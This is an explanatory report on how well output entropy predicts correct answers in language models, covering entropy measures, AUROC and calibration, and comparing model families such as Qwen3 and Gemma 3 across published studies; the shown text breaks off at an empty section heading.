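# Why output entropy predicts correct answers better in some language models than in others

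## Output entropy, correctness and how their link is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in current models often has more than 100,000 entries. Output entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and high when many tokens share it about equally.

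Wrong answers tend to have higher output entropy than correct ones, a tendency this report calls the entropy–correctness link. High entropy can therefore serve as a warning sign. The model already computes the probabilities needed to calculate it, so software can score a single answer with little extra computation and without an answer key or a second model. Developers use these scores to select answers for human checking or to estimate how often a model is right on a new kind of question. An entropy-based monitor is a rule or small classifier that does either job. The link is much stronger in some models than in others, and a threshold that flags most errors in one model may flag few in another.

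### The entropy of a single token

The model first produces a raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Figures below are in nats unless otherwise noted.

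If a toy vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.17 nats. More than four fifths of this entropy comes from the three unlikely tokens, although they hold only 3% of the probability. If all four tokens have probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four tokens. Real vocabularies have a far higher maximum entropy. For example, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B has a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, which gives a maximum of 17 bits, or 11.8 nats.

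Entropy describes the whole distribution, so it does not depend on which token the model then writes (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*). The model usually picks that token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. As it approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token and entropy falls to zero, while a very high temperature flattens the distribution and brings entropy close to its maximum. But according to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's interface and the serving software vLLM typically report probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. The sampling temperature then affects measured entropy only by changing the text the model has written so far.

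### When only the top twenty probabilities are available

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution, but customers of commercial services usually cannot. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the company's chat interface returns at most 20 tokens per position, may return fewer than the user requested, and may not support the same settings for reasoning models. For Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives a range of 1 to 20. Both services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, where zero means certainty and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens.

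Dong illustrates the format with a model that has to label a lukewarm restaurant review. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Converted back, these are probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves just under 1% for everything else. What entropy this step has depends on what one does with the missing 1%, and researchers do different things:

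- Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, a study of nine models on science and mathematics questions, add up −p log p over the top 20 tokens and leave the rest out. Applied to the three labels, this gives 0.080.
- Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, rescale the visible probabilities so that they add up to one. This gives 0.071.
- *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for mistakes in text that GPT-4o has transcribed from images, puts all the remaining probability into a single bucket and treats it as one more token. This gives 0.124, and the true entropy cannot be lower, because splitting a bucket into several tokens can only raise entropy.

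So the same step can yield entropy figures that differ by more than half, even though less than 1% of the probability is hidden. With 20 tokens instead of three, the hidden share would normally be smaller. Shapiro and colleagues measured the visible share across 12 models. The most likely token held 57–65% of the probability, the top five 88–98%, and the top 20 between 95% and 99.7%. Moslonka and colleagues report a much smaller hidden share for 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with less than 0.01% of the probability outside the top ten at the median token. But a median gives little information about the minority of flat distributions, where an error detector's accuracy matters most.

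*AdaKP* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, proves a limit on the error from rescaling. If the hidden tokens hold a share ε of the probability and the vocabulary has |V| entries, the rescaled entropy is below the true one by at most ε log |V| + H₂(ε), where H₂(ε) is the entropy of a two-way split into ε and 1 − ε. With 5% hidden and 150,000 entries, the first term is about 0.6 and the second about 0.2. Real errors should usually be well below this limit, since the worst case needs the hidden share to be spread evenly over nearly the whole vocabulary. The error can still be large for flat distributions. If 1,000 tokens have equal probability, the true entropy is 6.9, but rescaling the top 20 gives 3.0. Leaving out the rest without rescaling gives 0.14, which is lower than the value for the peaked four-token example above.

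### From tokens to a whole answer

A 200-token answer has 200 entropies, one for each token. To apply a single threshold, a monitor has to summarize them in one number, and the choice of summary statistic determines which information can be lost.

Two answers of 20 tokens each can have the same mean entropy, 0.1225, but different maxima. In the first, 19 tokens have an entropy of 0.05 and one, the token that gives a year, has 1.5. In the second, every token has an entropy of 0.1225. If the year is wrong, the first answer's high maximum hints at the error, but its mean does not. For this reason Moslonka and colleagues, whose basic measure is the mean, add maxima to the version they train on labelled answers. However, the maximum depends on one token, which may reflect a harmless choice between two ways of starting a sentence, and a longer answer has more chances to contain such a token.

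The 10% quantile is the entropy value that a tenth of the tokens fall below, so it measures the most predictable parts of the answer and hardly reacts to a single spike. The sum increases with spikes, but also with length. For example, 40 tokens at 0.10 add up to 4.0, while 20 tokens at 0.15 add up to only 3.0. A high sum therefore doesn't by itself show that the distribution was flat at any token. Sensitivity to length can still help when the long answers are the wrong ones, as often happens when a model has difficulty with a calculation.

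The mean, maximum, quantiles and sum of an answer's token entropies don't depend on the order of the tokens. Shapiro and colleagues tested how much order matters by training error detectors on log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B. The best detector that used only aggregate statistics reached an overall F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.430, while a small neural network that processed the probabilities in sequence reached 0.670. The network was also more flexible than the logistic regression and boosted decision trees it outperformed, so order may not account for the entire gap.

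A second group of measures uses the tokens the model actually wrote. The negative log-likelihood of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and one can again take the mean, maximum or sum over the answer. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the tokens the model might have written. The two often rise and fall together, but not always. If a model writes a token with probability 0.6, the negative log-likelihood is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 belongs to one token or is spread evenly over 400. The entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

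Token-probability uncertainty is a rescaled version of the mean negative log-likelihood. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, define it as one minus the geometric mean of the probabilities of the written tokens:

u = 1 − exp( (1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p(yᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token, given everything before it. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, its cube root is 0.71, and u is 0.29. The measure lies between 0 and 1 and requires only one probability per token. It shares the limitation of the negative log-likelihood, and because it is an average, a single improbable token can have little effect on it in a long answer.

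The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the answer grows, and its negative logarithm rises roughly linearly. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note that dividing this logarithm by length assumes that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. They think this is sometimes about right, but less so for quiz questions with short reference answers, where longer replies may well be more uncertain.

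### Semantic entropy

Every measure so far mixes doubt about the facts with freedom of wording. A model that could equally well write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" has a flat distribution at the first token and no doubt about the capital. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove this effect. The model answers the same question several times. A second, smaller model then checks each pair of answers and groups them if each one implies the other. Finally one adds up the probabilities within each group c and computes the entropy over groups, that is, over meanings:

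SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

In their worked example, three answers to "What is the capital of France?" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", each has a different meaning and the semantic entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two mean the same thing, so their probabilities are added to give 0.9 and the semantic entropy drops to 0.33.

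Semantic entropy can predict correctness considerably better than ordinary entropy over whole answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and compared the two measures across 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691 on the 0-to-1 scale explained below, where 0.5 is chance.

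Semantic entropy requires generating ten answers instead of one, then grouping them by meaning. The grouping can fail. When the model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the procedure counted two meanings and wrongly flagged a likely error. A more basic limit is that sampling only reveals errors that vary between answers. If a model has learned a common misconception in training, all ten answers will agree and semantic entropy will be low, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each question also gets a single score, which cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad answer to the same question.

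### AUROC: how well entropy ranks errors

Measuring the link between entropy and correctness requires a set of answers, each with an entropy score and a verdict of correct or wrong. The verdicts usually come from comparing each answer with a reference, and increasingly the judge is another language model. Moslonka and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 1,333 answers and found that they agreed on 95.7%. Random mistakes in the verdicts make any link look weaker than it is.

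The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots detected errors against false alarms at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose a model gives three correct answers with entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong ones with entropies of 0.4 and 0.9. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 has higher entropy than all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 has higher entropy than the correct ones at 0.1 and 0.2. The wrong answer therefore has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer has higher entropy than every correct one, 0.5 means that entropy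 is no better than chance at telling them apart, and a value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to have the higher entropy.

This measure depends only on the order of the entropies. Doubling every entropy in the example gives 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for the correct answers and 0.8 and 1.8 for the wrong ones, and the wrong answer still has the higher entropy in five of the six pairs. The results of a fixed threshold, however, depend on scale. A rule that flags every entropy above 0.3 catches both errors in the original example and raises one false alarm. After doubling, it raises two false alarms among the three correct answers, and if the entropies are halved instead, it misses one of the two errors. The scale can change even within one model, since switching from nats to bits multiplies every entropy by 1.44.

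The tables in *Entropy Sentinel* show this insensitivity to scale. Mean negative log-likelihood, perplexity (its exponential) and the geometric mean token probability have different units and ranges, but each is an increasing or decreasing function of the others. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on a set of competition mathematics problems, all three have an AUROC of 0.6983 when they are oriented so that higher scores mean more uncertainty. Token-probability uncertainty, which is one minus the geometric mean token probability, would have the same AUROC.

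AUROC requires each answer to be marked correct or incorrect, which can be a weakness for free-form answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to trivia questions from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the reference, then varied the minimum grade that counted as correct. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other uncertainty measures they tried when the cut-off was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8. Mathematics questions with a single numerical answer largely avoid this problem, which is one reason they are popular in this research.

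### Calibration: whether the numbers mean what they say

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A monitor needs calibrated probabilities if it estimates accuracy on a batch of answers by averaging them, but not if it only sends the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human.

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Tao and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

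ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the number of answers overall.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, assigning 95% confidence to 60 that are all correct and 85% confidence to 40 that are all wrong. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, which is very poor, and anyone who trusted the 85% would accept 40 wrong answers. Conversely, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Tao and colleagues evaluated 80 models and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good ranking of errors.

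ECE cannot be computed directly from entropy, because entropy is not a probability and can exceed 1. One first has to fit a curve that converts entropy into a probability of error, using answers already marked right or wrong. A common choice is the logistic curve, P = 1/(1 + exp(Ay + B)), where y is the score and A and B are fitted to the data. As long as the curve always rises, it doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about medical tests, which are evaluated with the same two measures. It also shows that a perfectly calibrated score can have any AUROC from 0.5 to 1, contradicting an earlier claim that calibration limits it to 0.83. So a few hundred labelled answers are often enough to fix miscalibration, but fixing a poor ranking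 usually requires a different score.

### Families, variants and four ways in which models differ

A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name and generation, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Its members usually share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a training recipe, but differ in their number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A model's name normally includes this number. Qwen3-8B, for example, has about 8 billion parameters.

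A model of a given size can also come in several variants. A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. It can include instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies, preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, reinforcement learning with rewards for success, and distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. Some post-trained models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Tao and colleagues tested Qwen3 as a base model, as a post-trained model and in thinking mode.

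These distinctions affect what an entropy figure measures. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token answer, the answer makes up about 1% of the tokens in the overall mean. Comparing a 4-billion-parameter model in thinking mode with an 8-billion-parameter model without it would be a poor way to measure the effect of size.

Even between well-matched models, "the link differs" can mean several things. The models in this table are invented, but among the real models they tested, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report a size inversion and AUROCs below 0.5 for some statistics.

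| Model | Entropies of correct answers | Entropies of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.8 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.17 |

Model B's entropy is twice model A's throughout, but it predicts errors equally well, so a monitor designed for A will work on B if its threshold is doubled.

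Models A and C have the same accuracy, three out of five, and the same five entropies, but they differ in how strongly entropy is linked to correctness. In C, both correct and wrong answers have high and low entropies, and neither a new threshold nor the usual increasing calibration curve can restore the ranking of correct answers over wrong ones. Average entropy is identical in both models, so it would not reveal the problem.

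Suppose A and C belong to one family, and A has 4 billion parameters while C has 12 billion. This is a size inversion, because the smaller model has the stronger link between entropy and correctness. The link measures how well entropy separates a model's errors from its correct answers, not how many errors the model makes, so C could answer far more questions correctly than A and the inversion would still hold. A developer who tested a monitor on A and assumed it would work at least as well on C would be wrong.

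Model D shows a sign reversal, with higher entropy on its correct answers. This could happen if a model uses a stock phrase when it repeats a common misconception but varies its wording when it answers correctly. A monitor that flags every answer with entropy above 0.45 would flag two of D's correct answers and miss both wrong ones. Flagging low-entropy answers instead would give an AUROC of 0.83, but only while the reversal holds, and a model may show it on one kind of question and not on another.

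## Families and siblings compared on science and mathematics problems

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro gave nine language models the same questions under the same settings, which allows a fairly clean comparison between families. The models have roughly 3 to 20 billion parameters and come from six families: Microsoft's Phi-3.5, Mistral's Ministral 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They include a smaller and a larger sibling from each of Ministral 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

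### From token entropies to an estimated accuracy

The questions come from ten benchmarks, including GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MatSciBench (materials science). Memoli Buffa and Del Corro prompted each model to solve the problem step by step and then give a final numerical answer. They used only instruction-tuned versions, sampled at temperature 0.5, limited each answer to 2,048 tokens and recorded the top 20 log-probabilities at each position. Another language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each response with the reference answer and marked it correct or wrong.

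They then summarized each answer's token entropies with eleven statistics: the mean, standard deviation and maximum, five quantiles, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the entropy accumulated over the tokens. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that an answer was correct from these statistics.

Each language model had its own random forest, trained only on that model's answers, so differences in entropy scale between models do not make the predictions worse. A forest can even learn that high entropy goes with correct answers, provided the pattern is the same in the training and test data.

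Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimate a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark without an answer key by averaging the forest's probabilities over all the answers. If the average is 0.62 and the model got 65% of the questions right, the absolute error is 0.03, or three percentage points. They report the median of these errors over the benchmarks.

Their other outcome measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the estimated order of the benchmarks, from easiest to hardest for the model, with the true order. Without ties it is

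ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of benchmarks and d is the difference between a benchmark's estimated and true rank. A value of 1 means that the order is exactly right, and 0 means that there is no overall relationship. With ten benchmarks, swapping two neighbours only lowers ρ to 0.99. Moving one benchmark six places, and thereby shifting six others by one place each, lowers it to 0.75.

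Like calibration and AUROC, the two measures can disagree: if every estimate is 20 points too high, the order is still perfect.

### Results for the nine models

In the main run, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained each forest on an easy benchmark, GSM8K, and a hard one, OlympiadBench. In further runs, they tested on each of the ten benchmarks in turn after training on the other nine.

| Model | Median error, trained on two | ρ, trained on two | Median error on the left-out benchmark | ρ, trained on nine |
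|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

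The estimates for Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smallest models, were typically within three percentage points of its true accuracy in the main run, and they put the benchmarks in exactly the right order. The estimates for most of the other models were also good. The correlations in the main run are all possible with ten benchmarks, but several are not possible with eight, so they seem to include the two benchmarks that the forest was trained on. This probably makes the results for all the models look slightly better than they would on entirely new benchmarks.

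GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, had the largest error in both sets of runs. With nine training benchmarks, its rank correlation rose to 0.96, but its median error on the left-out benchmark was 20 points. An operator could use such a monitor to find the subject in which GPT-OSS-20B is weakest, but shouldn't trust the monitor's estimate of the model's accuracy.

Qwen3-8B does poorly on both measures, and its contrast with Qwen3-4B is the study's clearest case of a smaller model doing better than a larger one in the same family. The gap remained with more training data. With nine training benchmarks, the median error on the left-out benchmark was 0.08 for Qwen3-4B and 0.18 for Qwen3-8B, and the rank correlations were 0.98 and 0.82. The errors also varied more across benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, with an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of 0.17, compared with 0.09 for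 Qwen3-4B.

The type of classifier doesn't explain the gap either. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried four set-ups, which differed in their training benchmarks and used random forests, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Qwen3-8B did worse than Qwen3-4B in all four, with errors of 0.12 to 0.19 compared with 0.08 to 0.11, and correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 compared with 0.94 to 0.98. A poor result in only one set-up would be weak evidence against a model, since the correlation for Ministral 3 3B fell to 0.79 in one set-up but was at least 0.95 in the other three.

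The choice of statistics matters more. When the forest received only accumulated entropy instead of all eleven statistics, the rank correlation for Qwen3-8B in the main run rose from 0.76 to 0.93, close to the 0.98 that Qwen3-4B reached in the same test. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the additional statistics may add noise when a model's link between entropy and correctness is weak. But the error in the accuracy estimates for Qwen3-8B also rose, from 0.12 to 0.18, twice that of Qwen3-4B. The simpler monitor therefore removes most of the gap in ranking, but its accuracy estimates are still better for the smaller model.

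The other two pairs of siblings are much closer. Gemma 3 4B does better than Gemma 3 12B only in rank correlation, which is slightly higher in both sets of runs. The 12B model has the lower error in the main run, and the two have equal errors on left-out benchmarks. The Ministral models have equal correlations in the main run and equal errors on left-out benchmarks. With nine training benchmarks, the 3B model has a correlation of 0.98 and the 8B model 0.95, a difference that amounts to a few neighbouring benchmarks changing places.

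### Single answers: the AUROC tables

A monitor can estimate accuracy on whole benchmarks very well and still be useless for judging single answers. If it gives every GSM8K answer a 90% chance of being correct and every OlympiadBench answer 30%, and those figures match the true accuracies, it has no error at the benchmark level and ranks the two benchmarks correctly. But within each benchmark it gives correct and wrong answers the same score, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The link between entropy and correctness concerns single answers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also published single-answer AUROCs for each summary statistic, and the figures below are theirs for MATH.

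| Model | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | 10% quantile | Accumulated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

With maximum entropy, Qwen3-4B reaches 0.92, while Qwen3-8B is hardly better than chance at 0.54.

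Qwen3-8B is the only one of the six models for which none of the four entropy statistics predicts correct answers well on MATH. Mean entropy does equally poorly for Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55, but other statistics work much better for these two models. Their AUROCs are 0.84 and 0.83 with maximum entropy, and 0.89 with accumulated entropy.

This weakness is much smaller on the other two benchmarks for which the tables give results:

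| Statistic | MATH: 4B | MATH: 8B | GSM8K: 4B | GSM8K: 8B | OlympiadBench: 4B | OlympiadBench: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Mean entropy | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 10% quantile | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Accumulated entropy | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

For maximum entropy, the gap between the two Qwen3 models shrinks from 0.38 on MATH to 0.10 on GSM8K and 0.11 on OlympiadBench. On GSM8K, the 10% quantile predicts correct answers equally well for both, and accumulated entropy predicts them better for Qwen3-8B than for Llama 3.1-8B (0.79) and both Gemma models (0.78 and 0.74).

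Qwen3-8B's entropy predicts correctness reasonably well on easy word problems and on olympiad problems, but hardly at all on MATH, which lies between them in difficulty. A general property of the model should not produce this pattern, so the cause may be specific to its MATH answers, possibly the way the experiment generated or graded them.

Whether the smaller Gemma model is ahead of the larger one can depend on the statistic. On MATH, the 4B model is ahead by 0.09 on mean entropy and by 0.01 on maximum entropy, but the 12B model is ahead by 0.02 on accumulated entropy. On GSM8K, the 12B model leads on maximum entropy and the 4B model on accumulated entropy. The 4B model is ahead on all four statistics only on OlympiadBench, by 0.01 to 0.04. The tables give no confidence intervals, so differences of a few hundredths could well be noise.

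### Real sign reversals

For GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, mean negative log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.33, so flagging answers with high values would work worse than flagging answers at random.

For Ministral 3 3B, maximum entropy is clearly linked to correctness in the expected direction, but the link is reversed for a closely related statistic, maximum negative log-likelihood, which depends on the least likely token the model wrote. On the same answers, the AUROC for maximum entropy is between 0.78 and 0.79 on MATH, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, while for maximum negative log-likelihood it is 0.37, 0.44 and 0.43, respectively. Wrong answers more often contain a point at which many tokens were plausible, but correct answers more often contain a very unlikely token. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the reversal to the model alone, since it depends on the statistic as well.

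The direction of the relationship can also change between benchmarks for the same model. The skewness of token entropies is high when most tokens have entropies near zero and a few have very high ones. On MATH, the correct answer has the higher skewness in 82% of pairs for Qwen3-4B but in 40% for Gemma 3 12B, so for Gemma higher skewness is slightly more common in wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, the figure for Gemma 3 12B is 70%, so higher skewness is more common in correct answers.

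These reversals affect the random forests less than a fixed rule would be affected, because a forest learns from labelled answers whether a high value indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. A reversal that appears on only some benchmarks is still a problem. A forest that learns from OlympiadBench that high skewness indicates a correct answer will wrongly apply that relationship to MATH.

### How far nine models can take the argument

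Memoli Buffa and Del Corro conclude that entropy can often track accuracy closely, that the strength of the link depends on the model, and that anyone who wants to use entropy as a monitor should first test it on the model in question. Their results support these conclusions. Their stronger claim, that Qwen3-8B's entropy is "inherently less predictive of correctness", is hard to reconcile with the model's AUROC of 0.80 for accumulated entropy on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

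The study can show that the models differ, but nine models are too few to establish whether family or size is the cause. Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS have only one model each, so any large errors for GPT-OSS-20B could be due to its family, size, training or the way it formats answers. Only the three pairs of siblings allow comparisons in which much else is roughly constant. With nine training benchmarks, the smaller sibling has the higher rank correlation in all three pairs. If size made no difference and each sibling were equally likely to have the higher correlation, this result would still occur one time in eight.

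A revised version of the paper adds a test on ordinary chatbot conversations, and the order reverses. The test uses about 1,300 turns from WildBench, a collection of real user requests in 11 categories. Since most of these requests have no single right answer, another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, scored the replies from 1 to 10. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a forest on ten categories, used it to predict the average score in the remaining one, and repeated this for every category. They calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and actual category scores follow a straight line.

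Phi-3.5-mini again had the highest correlation, at 0.91, followed by Llama 3.1-8B at 0.89. In all three pairs of siblings, the larger model now had the higher correlation: 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.79 for the 4B model; 0.54 for Qwen3-8B and 0.22 for Qwen3-4B; and 0.38 for Ministral 3 8B and −0.22 for the 3B model. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only 11 categories. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-4B runs from −0.44 to 0.72, which includes the figure for Qwen3-8B. It would be rash to conclude that larger models have the stronger link in conversation, or to treat the inversions on science and mathematics as a general feature of these families.

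Accumulated entropy, one of the best statistics on the mathematics problems, was nearly useless on conversations (0.14 for Phi-3.5-mini), where the mean and upper quantiles did best. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro say they have not identified which properties of architecture or training cause the differences between models.

### Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in other experiments

Other researchers have measured the link in some of the same models, and Qwen3-8B looks ordinary or even good in their results. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines how well the certainty of a model's token probabilities separates correct from wrong reasoning. The average AUROC across its datasets is 0.87 for Qwen3-8B and 0.85 for Qwen3-32B. The smaller sibling again does slightly better, but here the smaller sibling is the 8B model, and its score is high in absolute terms.

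Most of that score comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. When a correct and a wrong answer come from different questions, the correct one has the higher certainty 87% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Qwen3-32B. These figures drop to 63% and 64% when both answers are to the same question, and the smaller model no longer has an advantage.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) adds a third size, Qwen3-14B, which answered 84.4% of 500 GSM8K questions correctly. Together with Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's figures for GSM8K, its results give AUROCs for mean entropy of 0.81, 0.77 and 0.71 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The AUROCs for maximum entropy are 0.81, 0.71 and 0.72, so only mean entropy shows a steady decline. The 14B figures also come from a different set-up, in which the model always chose the most likely token, and the confidence interval for the mean entropy AUROC runs from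 0.64 to 0.77. Response length predicted the 14B model's errors better than entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.85.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with a third family, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, using two sizes of each. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B ran with and without thinking mode. Each model answered each of the 1,171 problems, drawn from five benchmarks, eight times. Unlike Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, Althoubi measured entropy only over the tokens of the final answer, not the working before it.

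On a 500-problem selection from MATH, the Qwen3 models all have AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.62, so lower entropy at the answer is weakly associated with correct answers, as expected. The Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 results all lie between 0.39 and 0.48, so higher entropy is slightly associated with correct answers. Over all five benchmarks, the Gemma 3 models are still below chance, at 0.45 and 0.46, but the Olmo 3 models have the highest values, at 0.60 and 0.62. A single model's AUROC can range from 0.39 on one benchmark to 0.80 on another, so the benchmark can matter more than the family. The two Gemma 3 models have almost the same AUROC over all five benchmarks, although one has more than twice as many parameters as the other.

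These results are compatible with the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 that Gemma 3 reached on MATH with maximum or accumulated entropy, because those statistics cover the whole response. The steps before a final answer often leave only one plausible number, so the entropy of the answer tokens can be close to zero even if an earlier step was wrong. Althoubi also calculated the entropy of the distribution of final answers across the eight attempts, a simple counterpart of semantic entropy for problems with short answers. Its average AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for every model. AUROC differed far less between families with this measure than with the entropy of the answer tokens.

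### Closed models on altered football rules

There is much less evidence for closed models. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) asked models to read the commentary on a penalty shoot-out and name the winner under rules that sometimes differed from real football. In one version a team scored by missing the goal, and in another the team with the fewest points won. The paper reports average output entropy for models from OpenAI and Google, which provide log-probabilities. It lists six entries, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but two of them are GPT-4o mini, listed once with a date in its name and once without.

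Wrong answers often had higher average entropy than correct ones, and models tended to score lower under rules where their average entropy was higher. Commercial models therefore also show the usual link between higher entropy and wrong answers. But Albright and colleagues present the results as scatter plots of averages, without AUROCs, so readers cannot tell how much the entropies of correct and wrong answers overlap or whether the link is as strong as in the open models. Some of the averages may also rest on very few errors. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini got 99 of 100 shoot-outs right under the ordinary rules, leaving only one wrong answer to average.

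## Whether the link follows parameter count or accuracy

A developer who wants to monitor a new model usually knows its size and benchmark scores before testing it, and either might predict how well entropy will flag the model's errors. If the link between entropy and correctness improves with size, Qwen3-8B's weak results on MATH are an exception. If it improves with accuracy, a small but well-trained model should do as well as a larger, older one with the same scores. If it follows neither, the developer has to measure the link in the new model. Size and accuracy normally rise together within a family, so separating their effects requires comparisons between families.

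### One series of models in 2022

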